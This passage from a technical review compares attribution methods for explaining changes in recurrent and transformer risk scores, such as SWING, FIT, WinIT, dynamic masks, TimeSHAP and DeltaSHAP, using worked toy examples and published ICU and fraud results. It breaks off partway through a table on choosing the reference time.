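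The step-by-step difference and the wrapper both satisfy completeness for the score change, but they differ on whether the old inputs contributed to it. Another approach, *DeltaSHAP*, adapts Shapley values to changes between consecutive predictions.

### SWING

The wrapper does not settle which reference to use. With zeros, the path still runs through records unlike any real patient's. Kim and colleagues argue that the most realistic reference is the recent past, and they built a new method on this idea, Shifted Window Integrated Gradients or SWING. It takes five steps:

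1. Take the window one step before each endpoint as a reference. This gives two reference windows, $X_{t_0-1}$ and $X_{t_1-1}$.
2. Draw a path from each reference to each endpoint, four paths in all.
3. Route each path through all the windows in between. A path from $X_5$ to $X_8$ goes first to $X_6$, then to $X_7$, then to $X_8$, in a straight line each time.
4. Move along each path in small steps. At each one, multiply the movement of every value by its gradient, and add up the products.
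5. Average the weights from the two paths that end at $X_{t_1}$, and subtract the average from the two that end at $X_{t_0}$.

The method uses intermediate windows because a straight line between distant windows would again pass through unrealistic records. Halfway between the windows for 2 pm and 3 pm, every value is the average of two neighboring hours. That is plausible for a heart rate but less plausible for the coma scale, which has separate inputs for its levels in their data. When a patient's level changes, the midpoint is half one level and half another.

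Using two references for each endpoint looks redundant, but completeness depends on it. The weights along any path sum to the score at its end minus the score at its start, so with $B_0 = X_{t_0-1}$ and $B_1 = X_{t_1-1}$ the total is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2f(X_{t_1}) - f(B_0) - f(B_1)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2f(X_{t_0}) - f(B_0) - f(B_1)\big] = f(X_{t_1}) - f(X_{t_0}).$$

Both references appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel. If each endpoint had only its own reference, the total would be $[f(X_{t_1}) - f(B_1)] - [f(X_{t_0}) - f(B_0)]$, which is the latest one-step change minus the one-step change at $t_0$. In the windowed example, that is 2.30 − 1.12 = 1.18, which measures whether the rise is speeding up rather than how large it is.

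A window is a row of slots, and moving to the next window shifts every input one slot to the left. A path between two windows changes each slot from its old value to its new one, so it compares every input with its neighbor in time. A heart rate that stays at 130 changes no slot and gets no weight, which suits an explanation of a change. But a single spike in an otherwise steady record changes two slots, even though the spike was already in the record. The value in the slot it leaves falls, and the value in the slot to the left rises.

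The windowed example shows where the weights end up. Its inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, where the 0 stands for the time before the first real input. The windows are $X_1 = (0, 1)$, $X_2 = (1, 1)$ and $X_3 = (1, 2)$, with scores of 0.5, 1.62 and 3.92.

| Path | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ through $X_2$ to $X_3$ | not in $X_3$ | 1.12 | 2.30 |
| $X_2$ to $X_3$ | not in $X_3$ | 0 | 2.30 |
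| $X_1$ to $X_2$ | 1.12 | 0 | not in $X_2$ |
| $X_2$ to $X_2$ (no movement) | 0 | 0 | not in $X_2$ |
| SWING | −0.56 | 0.56 | 2.30 |

The weights sum to 2.30, as completeness requires. The third input's weight is easy to interpret, but the second's is not. On the first leg of the longest path, the left slot changes from 0 to 1 because the first input replaces the empty value. That slot receives the credit of 1.12, and because it holds the second input in the final window, the second input gets a positive weight for the arrival of the first. The first input gets the same amount with a minus sign, so the error, if it is one, cancels in the sum.

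A careless implementation can make this worse. Rajkumar and colleagues, who use SWING to monitor datacenters and study how often to recompute it, point out that the four sets of weights refer to slots in different windows, so each weight must be matched to the time its input arrived before any subtraction. Otherwise, the weight on the left slot of $X_2$, which holds the first input, would cancel against the weight on the left slot of $X_3$, which holds the second.

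SWING is also slower than ordinary integrated gradients, taking 0.35 seconds per explanation compared with 0.08 in Kim and colleagues' measurements. When $t_0$ and $t_1$ are 24 steps apart, the longest path has 25 legs, so the default of 50 points allows only two points per leg.

### Which parts of SWING help

Kim and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed to find out what each part contributes. They used an LSTM that predicts from 48 hours of intensive-care data whether a patient will die within the next 24 hours, and explained changes over 24 steps. In one test, they removed the 50 highest-ranked values one at a time and added up the changes in $g$, so a higher total is better. In another, they did the same with the 50 lowest-ranked values, so a lower total is better. They also measured the correlation between the size of the weights and the effects of removal.

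| Version | Highest-ranked removed (higher is better) | Lowest-ranked removed (lower is better) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SWING | 41.1 | 60.3 | 0.21 |
| One reference per endpoint | 55.0 | 71.0 | 0.19 |
| No past window as reference | 40.6 | 80.6 | 0.16 |
| No past window as reference, no intermediate windows | 45.8 | 104.1 | 0.20 |
| References taken at the endpoints themselves | 33.8 | 82.3 | 0.11 |
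| References 3 steps back | 42.0 | 68.5 | 0.19 |
| References 10 steps back | 41.0 | 76.6 | 0.17 |

The full method is clearly best at identifying values that do not matter, but the version with one reference per endpoint, which lacks completeness, is better at identifying those that do, scoring a third higher (55.0 against 41.1). That version also scored higher on three related measures, one that averages over shorter lists of top-ranked values (32.4 against 26.5) and two that first average the weights over neighboring explanation times (53.1 against 50.6, and 33.1 against 32.3). Kim and colleagues describe this as sacrificing a small margin for better results on the lowest-ranked values. That description fits the last two measures, but hardly the drop from 55.0 to 41.1.

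The success of the reduced version is surprising, because its weights add up to the difference between two one-step changes a day apart, rather than to the 24-step change. It probably succeeds because the test removes a reading by forward-fill, which replaces it with the previous reading. The reduced version multiplies the difference between the two readings by the gradient at $t_1$ minus the gradient at $t_0$. This product is approximately the effect of the replacement on $g$, so the weights and the test measure nearly the same thing. This would not explain why the full version does better on the lowest-ranked values.

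For all versions at this gap, removing the 50 lowest-ranked values changed $g$ more than removing the 50 highest-ranked ones, the reverse of what a good ranking should produce. When $t_0$ and $t_1$ were adjacent, the full method's totals were in the expected order, at 23.9 for the highest-ranked values and 17.8 for the lowest-ranked. The evidence for SWING is therefore much better for changes from one step to the next than for the changes a doctor would see on returning after a day.

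## Removing or replacing inputs

A bank or hospital that licenses a risk model may receive only its scores, with no access to gradients or hidden states. It can still change one past input, run the model again and record how far the score moves. This method is known as occlusion:

$$a_t = p_{t_1}(x) - p_{t_1}(x \text{ with } x_t \text{ replaced}).$$

A positive weight means the input raised the score. Occlusion also works where the score has leveled off and the gradient is zero, because the replacement can be far from the original value. It requires one extra run per input, although a system that has saved its hidden states can restart from the step it changed.

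### What to put in the input's place

A network needs some value at every step, so removing an input means replacing it with something else. In the running example, zeros and forward-filling give different results:

| Input | Value | Drop in score with zero | Drop in score with forward-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.00 | (no earlier value) |
| Second | 1 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 4.88 | 2.94 |

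Replacing inputs with zeros gives weights that sum to 9.31, although the score is 5.92. The score contains products of two inputs, and removing either input removes the whole product, so each product counts twice. The excess of 3.39 is the sum of these products.

The replacement value determines which effect is measured. Setting the third input to zero measures its effect relative to an average result, because zero is the average in a normalized hospital record. Forward-filling measures only the effect of the rise from 1 to 2. A doctor who has never seen the patient may want the first measurement, while one who remembers yesterday's result probably wants the second. As with integrated gradients, the analyst also has to decide whether to reset the presence indicator.

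Inputs can also be replaced with random values. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) compares drawing the replacement uniformly at random with drawing it from the values the same feature takes elsewhere in the data. The second method avoids impossible values but still ignores the patient's history. A heart rate of 70 is common but would be strange between two readings of 130. In the paper's simulated series, which had steady upward or downward trends, both methods gave noisy results because many of the drawn values did not fit the trend.

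### FIT: how much of a shift one result accounts for

Tonekaboni and colleagues' own method, Feature Importance in Time or FIT, reverses the procedure. It keeps one new result, hides the others that arrived at the same step, and checks how close the model comes to its actual prediction. For a set $S$ of new results at time $t$, the score is

$$I(x_{S,t}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big).$$

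Here $X_{0:t}$ is the record up to $t$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When there are two possible outcomes and the distributions give risks $P$ and $Q$, it equals $P\ln\frac{P}{Q} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-Q}$. The first KL term measures how far the prediction has moved since the previous step, and the second measures how much of that distance remains when the model receives only the results in $S$.

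Computing the second term requires values for the hidden results. FIT gets them from a generator, a second recurrent network trained on the same records, which needs no outcome data. The generator predicts the next measurements from the patient's past as a joint normal distribution. FIT conditions this distribution on the result it has kept, draws the others many times, runs the risk model on each draw and averages the predictions. If FIT keeps a high lactate, for example, and high lactate usually comes with a fast heart rate, the drawn heart rates will usually be fast too.

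For example, a patient's risk rises from 10% to 40% when three results arrive:

| New result | Risk if only this result is known | FIT score |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 35% | 0.31 |
| Temperature | 10% | 0 |
| Heart rate | 8% | −0.08 |

Lactate alone almost reproduces the new prediction, so it gets nearly the maximum score. Temperature accounts for none of the shift. Heart rate gets a negative score because knowing it alone moves the prediction away from 40%.

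The sign of the score does not show whether a result raised or lowered the risk. Had the risk fallen from 90% to 60%, with lactate alone giving 65%, lactate would still have scored 0.31. A strong result can also score below zero if it moves the risk well past its final value. If lactate alone had raised the risk to 80% and other results had brought it back to 40%, lactate would have scored −0.07, although it was the most alarming finding of the hour. When the prediction does not change, the first term is zero and no result can score above zero, even if an alarming result and a reassuring one have canceled each other out.

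When many results arrive together, each may account for little of the shift in the prediction, so all their scores approach zero. FIT can instead score them as a group, such as a panel of blood tests. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider this important in medicine, where a combination of changes may be a warning sign even when the separate changes are not.

### WinIT: effects that arrive later

FIT scores a reading only by how much the prediction shifts at the step when the reading arrives, so it misses any delayed effect. Occluding the old reading does not reliably reveal a delayed effect either. If a fever began at 2 pm, the readings at 3 pm and 4 pm also show it, so replacing only the 2 pm reading may hardly change the score.

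Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, deal with this by subtracting one removal from another. Write $i_a^b$ for the size of the change in the prediction at time $b$ when a generator replaces all readings of one feature from time $a$ through $b$. The importance of the reading at $a$ for the prediction at $b$ is then

$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b, \qquad I(b,b) = i_b^b.$$

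Suppose the risk at 4 pm is 50%. If the generator replaces the temperatures from 2 pm on, it sees no fever in the earlier readings and produces normal values, and the risk drops to 20%. If it replaces only those from 3 pm on, it has seen the fever begin and continues it, so the risk drops only to 45%. The 2 pm reading therefore gets 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. (The published formula adds up the changes for both outcomes, which doubles these numbers.)

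The method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), then averages $I(a,b)$ over the predictions that follow the reading, up to a fixed number of steps. This average measures the reading's influence across those predictions. The single term $I(a,t_1)$, which the method also provides, would be more useful to a doctor responding to an alert at $t_1$.

If the three inputs of the running example are readings of one test, and zeros replace the generated values, the terms for the last score are 0.20, 0.83 and 4.88. Apart from rounding, they sum to exactly 5.92, because each subtraction cancels part of the next term. However, the method credits each product of two readings entirely to the later one.

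WinIT does not show direction either. Suppose the risk is 50%, and would still be 50% without the temperature readings from 2 pm onward. Adding back only the 2 pm reading might give 30%, which would make it reassuring, or 70%, which would make it alarming. The reading's weight is 0 − 20 = −20 points in both cases. *DeltaSHAP* names the missing direction and the time it takes to run a generator as the main obstacles to using FIT and WinIT in hospitals. The generator is also a source of error, since a poor forecast of a patient's temperature would distort the weights even if the risk model were simple.

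### Learning which inputs to keep

Another approach is to search for a small set of inputs that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, assign each feature $i$ at each time $t$ a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1. An input with a mask value of 1 keeps its real value, and one with 0 is replaced by an average $\mu_{t,i}$ of the same feature at neighboring times:

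$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}.$$

Their method, Dynamask, adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}}(M) + \lambda_a\,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|.$$

The first term is small if the masked record produces nearly the same prediction as the real one. The second compares the sorted mask values with a list $r_a$ made up of a chosen fraction $a$ of ones and the rest zeros, so it limits how many inputs the mask keeps and pushes the mask values toward zero or one. The optional third term favors masks that change little from one step to the next. Repeating the search for different fractions and taking the smallest $a$ whose error is below a tolerance gives the smallest sufficient set.

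Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer nearly binary masks because they are easier to read. A mask with three values of 0.9 and seven zeros singles out three inputs. A mask with ten values of 0.5 contains about the same amount of information by their measure, but it doesn't distinguish between the inputs.

A mask that replaces each value with an average of its neighbors detects sudden changes but can miss a long-standing problem that keeps the risk high. If a heart rate has been 130 all day, its average is also 130, so masking it leaves the risk score unchanged.

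In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) sees little reason to fix the replacements in advance and learns them together with the mask. This added freedom might produce replacements unlike any real record. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) raises this concern and trains its replacements to move toward contrasting samples while staying within the range of the data.

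A mask can also work by deletion. Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network’s Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, looked for the fewest inputs they had to set to zero to bring a child's predicted risk of death down to about zero. They minimized

$$f(M \odot x) + \lambda\,\lVert 1 - M \rVert_1,$$

where $f$ is the predicted risk and every entry of $M$ is 0 or 1. They insisted on a binary mask because half a chest X-ray makes no sense as an input. Since gradient descent cannot search over binary values, they first optimized a nearly binary mask and then looked for the best cutoff at each hour.

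Zero was a meaningful replacement value for one LSTM because, after the first hour, its inputs were only hour-to-hour changes in 398 features. Setting an entry to zero therefore means that the feature did not change that hour. If a heart rate jumps by 20 at 2 pm and stays there, the record contains one entry of +20 followed by zeros. Setting that entry to zero removes the rise from the rest of the record, leaving no later copies for the model to use. However, the mask cannot select an entry that is already zero, so a drug dose that stays high for two days can never appear in the explanation after the hour it began.

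Ho and colleagues illustrate the method with children whose predicted risk rose sharply. For a three-year-old with bleeding in the skull, intracranial pressure ranked third and the pressure driving blood to the brain ranked fifth, although diagnoses were not among the model's inputs. For an infant with whooping cough, breathing measurements ranked near the top, but the explanation was long, with 177 features receiving some credit during the 15 hours of rising risk. The mask also explains why the risk was above zero throughout the stay, which is slightly different from explaining why it rose.

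They compared the masks with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They applied KernelSHAP to each hour's new inputs. Averaged over all test patients, the two methods shared 39 of their top 50 features. The methods therefore mostly agreed on which features matter in general, but this result doesn't show whether they would pick the same event for a given child. Explaining a whole stay took a median of 4.6 minutes with masks and just under a minute with KernelSHAP.

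Keeping and deleting can give different answers when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose either lactate or blood pH is enough to convince the network that a patient is in shock. A mask that keeps as little as possible will keep one and drop the other, and a doctor might conclude that the dropped result did not matter. A mask that deletes inputs until the risk disappears has to delete both. (Both kinds of mask also need gradients from the model, so they are no help to a user who receives only scores.)

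### Shapley values over a sequence

Shapley values take account of what else is present when an input appears. Start with every input replaced, restore the real ones one at a time, and credit each with the change in the score at that moment. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. Written over coalitions, meaning sets $S$ of inputs already restored, it is

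$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $v(S)$ is the score with only those in $S$ restored. The running example has six orders, and here zeros replace the missing inputs:

| Order of restoring | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 4.88 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.20 | 2.43 | 3.28 |
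| 2, 1, 3 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 4.88 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 3.60 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.48 | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| Average | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.44 |

Each row and the average sum to the score of 5.92, up to rounding. Occlusion uses only the credit an input gets when it comes last, so its weights add up to more than the score here. The averages equal the weights from integrated gradients because the toy score contains nothing more complicated than squares and products of two inputs. The averages and the integrated gradients weights can differ for other functions.

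The number of coalitions doubles with every input. The median sequence for Bento and colleagues' fraud model had about 139 events, which gives $2^{139}$ coalitions. Their method, TimeSHAP, scores up to 32,000 sampled coalitions and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients estimate the Shapley values. TimeSHAP replaces each input missing from a coalition with its average value in the training data.

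TimeSHAP can restore and replace whole events, which shows when something important happened, or whole features, which shows what kind of information mattered. It can also score cells, each a single feature of a single event. A sequence of 50 events with 40 features has 2,000 cells, so the method individually scores only the cells that belong to both an important event and an important feature, and groups the rest.

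Bento and colleagues shorten long histories by merging old events into a single input. The algorithm splits the sequence into an older and a newer part and calculates the Shapley value of each, which takes only four coalitions. It starts with the split just before the newest event and moves back until the older part's value is below 0.025 in magnitude, then merges the events in that part. With this threshold, the median length of the sequences that triggered an alert fell from 138.5 to 14. The relative standard deviation of the estimates over repeated runs also fell, from 1.71 to 0.98, which is still large.

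The block's value is a total, so it can be small even if some events in the block were important. For example, a suspicious login and a reassuring one could cancel each other out, and the algorithm would hide both.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score and earlier events for 59%, but the split varied widely between cases. In one sequence of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction triggered the alert but contributed only 0.001, so earlier events effectively determined the score. The largest contribution, 0.48, came from a change of account settings four events earlier, followed by a login and then transactions, a pattern that fraud analysts know from stolen accounts. In another sequence, with a score of 0.57, the unusually large amount of the latest transaction contributed 0.21 by itself, though it was only one of more than 2,000 cells.

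The explanations also helped find problems in the model. The client's age had a high weight, and a later audit found more false alarms for older clients. Two features had a weight of zero in every sequence, and each turned out to have the same value throughout the data. These findings are more persuasive than the agreement with analysts' expectations because the researchers could check them without relying on the explanations.

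### DeltaSHAP: crediting only what is new

TimeSHAP explains the current score, including the part that was already there yesterday. *DeltaSHAP* limits the calculation to the features measured at the latest step. It takes four steps:

1. Forward-fill all the new measurements and compute the score, as if nobody had measured anything at this step.
2. Put the new measurements in a random order and restore them one by one, recording the change in the score each time.
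3. Repeat this for a chosen number of random orders and average the changes for each measurement.
4. Rescale the averages so that they sum to the score with the new data minus the score without them.

Forward-filling only the new measurements takes far fewer runs than explaining the whole record, because few arrive at once, and it needs no generator. The hospital's software also forward-fills missing values, so the LSTM's training data included many such records.

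The final rescaling step looks unnecessary. In each order, the changes sum to the full difference because every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so averages over any number of complete orders also have the correct sum. Rescaling would not correct an uneven division between measurements either, since it multiplies every measurement's share by the same factor.

For example, a patient has a new lactate and a new heart rate:

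| New results restored | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Lactate only | 30% |
| Heart rate only | 25% |
| Both | 50% |

Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 17.5. Heart rate adds 5 or 20, so its weight is 12.5. The two weights add up to 30 points, the full rise in risk from 20% to 50%. Both weights are positive, so the doctor can see that both results raised the risk.

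*DeltaSHAP* presents this difference as the change between consecutive predictions, but the two need not be equal. The 20% is what the model would predict now without the new results, whereas the previous prediction came from an earlier window. If that prediction was 15%, the risk rose by 35 points and the weights explain only 30 of them. If it was 55%, the risk fell by 5 points even though both weights are positive. Such gaps can arise when old readings leave the window or when repeating an old value itself changes the risk. In the running example, *DeltaSHAP* would explain 2.94 of the 4.30 rise, as temporal integrated gradients do.

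If nobody measures anything in an hour, no input gets credit, even if the risk score changes. Old results also get no credit when a new one makes them more alarming. This may be a reasonable simplification for a nurse who wants to know which of the latest readings to check. An auditor would also need to see the previous score and the score without the new data.

### Unrealistic records and redundant inputs

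Replacing inputs independently can produce a patient who could not exist, such as one whose temperature jumps up and down from hour to hour. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) examines this problem for dynamic survival models, which predict a patient's chance of survival over time and update the prediction after each visit. It computes a Shapley value for each pair of a feature and a time interval. The marginal version replaces removed values with values from other patients, ignoring the values that were kept. The conditional version predicts each removed value from the previous interval with a linear model and adds random noise.

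The marginal and conditional versions can disagree about which visits mattered most. For Dynamic-DeepHit, a model of liver disease, the marginal version gave almost all the weight to the latest visit, while the conditional version gave more to earlier ones. Anokhina and colleagues regard a concentration on the latest visit as a possible artifact of unrealistic records. But in Dynamic-DeepHit the last measurement has a direct path to the output as well as one through the recurrent network, so the marginal version's ranking may accurately reflect how the model works.

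Their test on simulated patients gave mixed results. For Dynamic-DeepHit, the conditional version's error was twice that of the marginal version (0.027 against 0.013) and no better than random weights. For a second model, it was half as large (0.0032 against 0.0064). The correct answers in this test also used conditional sampling, so the conditional version should have had an advantage. The choice is again between following the model and following the data. Conditional sampling follows the data, so an old result can get credit just because it predicts a newer one that the model uses.

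Nguyen and Guilloux (2026), in *DynSurvX*, try to make such explanations fast enough to recompute at every visit. They first treat the whole history of each test as a single input and keep only tests with a large Shapley value. They then divide those tests' histories into shorter and shorter intervals, splitting an interval further only if it matters. This took 41% to 80% less computation than WindowSHAP, an earlier method that groups neighboring time steps. The first stage has a weakness similar to that of pruning in TimeSHAP, because it may discard a test that matters only briefly or whose effects cancel over time. Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge the risk of missing brief effects and recommend trying several thresholds.

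Three models of breast cancer survival had similar, only moderate accuracy but clearly different input rankings. One relied mainly on two tumor markers, while another gave more weight to fixed characteristics of the patient. A doctor should therefore be careful about treating any one of these rankings as a fact about the disease.

Redundant inputs cause a different error. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model on data with two equally noisy copies of the same signal. They measured how much accuracy the model lost when both copies were missing, then checked how much of that loss each method attributed to the pair. When the copies were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98), removing them one at a time attributed only 50% of the loss to the pair, while Shapley values attributed 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the methods differed by less than the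 variation between runs.

A short calculation reproduces the 50%. Suppose the network predicts a signal $s$ by averaging the two copies, and a missing copy becomes zero. Without one copy, the prediction is $s/2$ and the squared error is $s^2/4$. Without both, the squared error is $s^2$. The errors from the two single removals therefore add up to $s^2/2$, half the error from removing both. In the Shapley calculation, restoring the first copy reduces the error by $\tfrac{3}{4}s^2$ and restoring the second reduces it by $\tfrac{1}{4}s^2$. Averaged over both orders, each copy is credited with $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2$, and the credits add up to the full $s^2$.

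The shortfall comes partly from measuring squared error. If we measured the change in the prediction instead, removing either copy from this averaging network would lower the prediction by $s/2$, and the sum would be correct. But a network that needs only one of the two copies would make the same prediction after either one was removed, so occlusion would rank both at the bottom. Occlusion therefore gives too much total credit to inputs that reinforce each other, as in the running example, and too little to inputs that can replace each other.

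Zhao and colleagues also show how to reduce sampling by following each random order with its reverse. If a function contains only effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. The running example is such a function. Its third input receives 4.88 under the order 1, 2, 3 and 2.00 under the order 3, 2, 1, and the average, 3.44, is its Shapley value. Networks with more complicated interactions need more orders, and how much the reversal helps varies between models.

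TempShap cannot explain a live alert because it divides the forecast's error among the inputs, which requires the actual outcome. A positive weight means that an input made the forecast more accurate rather than higher. In deletion tests that replaced inputs with average values, TempShap's rankings did better than those from one-at-a-time removal, but this advantage disappeared when the replacements depended on the remaining inputs.

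## What happens to the ranking at each update

A live risk score changes whenever data arrive, and each new score can have its own explanation, a map of weights over all the inputs so far. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) uses intensive-care records with 231 features at 2,016 five-minute steps, which cover a week. A map of the full week has 231 × 2,016 = 465,696 weights. With one map per step, each covering only the inputs that had arrived by then, the total is about 470 million weights for one patient.

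A doctor sees only the few highest-ranked inputs. If a potassium result ranks second at 2:00 and is missing from the list at 2:05, she needs to know whether the patient's condition has changed or only the calculation has.

### Fixed weights or delayed effects

Ideally, the weights would always add up to the score, and each event would keep the weight it got on arrival. Only one rule does both. Write $a_j(t)$ for the weight of event $j$ in the explanation of the score at step $t$, and suppose that at every step

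$$\sum_{j \le t} a_j(t) = p_t - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If old weights never change, then $a_j(t) = a_j(t-1)$ for every earlier event. Subtracting the equation for step $t-1$ from the one for step $t$ cancels all of them and leaves

$$a_t(t) = p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

The newest event must receive the whole change, as in the step-by-step difference of Hardt and colleagues. (If $c$ is the score of a reference sequence and drifts over time, the newest event gets the score change minus the drift.)

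The price is that such a rule cannot show a delayed effect, because that would require the weight of an old event to change. Suppose a fourth input of 0 follows the inputs 1, 1 and 2 in the running example. The hidden state decays to 2.752, and the score falls from 5.92 to 3.79. Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros give these weights after each step:

| Explanation | Score | First input | Second input | Third input | Fourth input |
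|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, step 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | | |
| Integrated gradients, step 2 | 1.62 | 0.72 | 0.90 | | |
| Integrated gradients, step 3 | 5.92 | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.44 | |
| Integrated gradients, step 4 | 3.79 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Step-by-step difference, fixed on arrival | | 0.50 | 1.12 | 4.30 | −2.13 |

The step-by-step difference attributes the fall of 2.13 to an input of zero. Integrated gradients assign that input no weight and reduce the weights of the other three, so a doctor comparing the last two lists sees lower weights for three old results and no new finding.

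Every other method lacks at least one of the two properties. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and TimeSHAP preserve the sum, but their old weights can change. The same is true of RETAIN and the additive networks, whose contributions add up in log odds. Odds ratios stay fixed, but their sum has no useful meaning. FIT scores each result only once, when it arrives, so its weights also stay fixed, but it does not preserve the sum. *DeltaSHAP* credits only newly measured features, so it never revises an old weight, but its weights can miss part of the change since the previous score. Plain gradients, occlusion, WinIT, learned masks and attention weights have neither property. Attention weights sum to 1 regardless of the score, and old ones shrink when softmax includes a new event.

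A display can reduce the conflict by adding a line that isn't tied to any single event. With $t_0 = 2$ and $t_1 = 3$, the decomposition theorem of Kim and colleagues means the list can show 3.44 for the third input and 0.86 for "earlier results". The total is right and each earlier result keeps its weight, but the doctor has to ask for details to learn which earlier results became more important.

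### When neighboring maps differ

Yadav and Subbian examined how much the maps change. They trained a small transformer to predict, every five minutes, whether a patient's circulation would fail within the next 12 hours. The model reached an AUC of 0.972. They applied 14 attribution methods to its predictions for two patients, each with a complete seven-day record and more than one period of failure.

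Nine of the methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, produce a separate map for each prediction. Yadav and Subbian compared these methods' maps for two adjacent steps in a patient whose circulation was already failing. They would expect little to change within five minutes in such a patient, but the maps differed sharply. The gradient and SHAP methods gave most weight to the current step and almost none to the past, which made their maps useless for finding early signs. Methods that altered one cell at a time produced maps resembling random noise.

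The other five methods produced one map for the whole stay. FIT's weights jumped from step to step. The software routine Temporal Integrated Gradients, which is not the method of Hardt and colleagues, put most of its weight on one or two features and hardly varied over time. RETAIN's weights were smooth but covered a narrow range, and the large ones appeared mostly after failure had begun. Two learned masks, Dynamask and Enguehard's version with learned replacements, varied least from step to step and gave higher weights before or near the onset. Yadav and Subbian therefore favor learned masks, partly because developers can penalize abrupt changes in the weights during the search for a mask.

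Their results only partly support this recommendation. They compared two integrated gradients maps made five minutes apart, but only one map from each mask, so they could not measure how much a mask's map changes between steps. A fair comparison would fit one mask to the prediction at the first step and another to the prediction at the second. Dynamask can also penalize differences between adjacent steps, so smooth weights may reflect the penalty rather than the model. A mask fitted to the whole stay also uses predictions from after the onset, which doctors do not have before it. This matters less for Yadav and Subbian, who want a tool for debugging models, not for bedside decisions.

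The study also covers only two patients and tests a transformer, not a recurrent network. Nobody knew which inputs the model used, so the smoother maps could have been less accurate. Yadav and Subbian report that inputs from after the prediction influenced occlusion-type maps. In a model that blocks future inputs, replacing one of them cannot change the score, so its weight must be zero. A nonzero weight indicates a fault in the blocking or the software, not a weakness of occlusion.

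The ranking can also change for a good reason, because the model now uses the past differently. Suppose the score is $p = \tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2)$, where $u$ keeps 50% of its value at each step and $v$ keeps 90%. A fever adds 3 to $u$, and at the same step low blood pressure adds 2 to $v$. Integrated gradients give the fever 4.5 and the blood pressure 2. One step later, without any new input, $u$ is 1.5 and $v$ is 1.8, so the fever gets 1.13 and the blood pressure 1.62. The ranking has reversed, and the new order correctly describes the model.

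Changes in the data can have the same effect. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, kept their models fixed while simulated data moved between stable and unstable periods. The models' AUC never fell below 0.93, but for the unstable periods the typical SHAP values shifted whenever the pattern in the data did. Their index locates such shifts but does not identify the cause. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also expects attributions to change smoothly only while the data do, and it makes exceptions for genuine events. Yadav and Subbian chose steps in the middle of a failure, where a sudden event is less likely than at the onset, but a new drug or laboratory result could still have arrived between those steps.

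Some of the reported difference between successive maps may arise only because the current step moves over one column at each update. If most of the weight falls on the current step, it sits in column 199 of one map and column 200 of the next, so a cell-by-cell comparison shows that nearly everything has changed, even if blood pressure ranks first in both. Adding up each feature's weights over time before comparing the maps would remove this effect. The near-zero weights on past steps may also be accurate, because earlier columns may add little to the prediction if the current column already holds a copy of every variable's latest value.

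To check a suspicious change in the ranking, an analyst can first run the method twice on the same step. If the method samples at random, this shows how much of the change could be noise. The analyst can then remove one old input and rerun the model at both steps. If the input's weight has fallen from 0.10 to 0.02, removing it should affect the second score much less than the first. This check is needed even when the map is smooth, because a method that returned the same map for every patient would be perfectly stable without showing what drove each prediction. *NVExplain* (2026) presents a method for explaining forecasting models and treats its stability and faithfulness as separate properties. The method's map was far smoother than TimeSHAP's (0.010 against 0.474 on a measure of variation).

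Yadav and Subbian also see no clear way to combine the maps of successive steps. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, propose adding up the weights an input receives in the overlapping windows that contain it. The total measures how much the input mattered across those predictions. It suits a review after the stay better than a live alert, because older inputs have appeared in more windows. In the running example, the integrated-gradient totals after three steps are 2.32 for the first input and 2.28 for the second, although the second outranks the first in every map that contains both.

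### Choosing the reference time

An explanation of a score change also depends on $t_0$. With the fourth input of 0 included, subtracting the integrated gradients at $t_0$ from those at step 4 gives three different accounts of the same score:

| Reference time | Score change | First input | Second input | Third input | Fourth input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | −2.13 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −1.24 | 0 |
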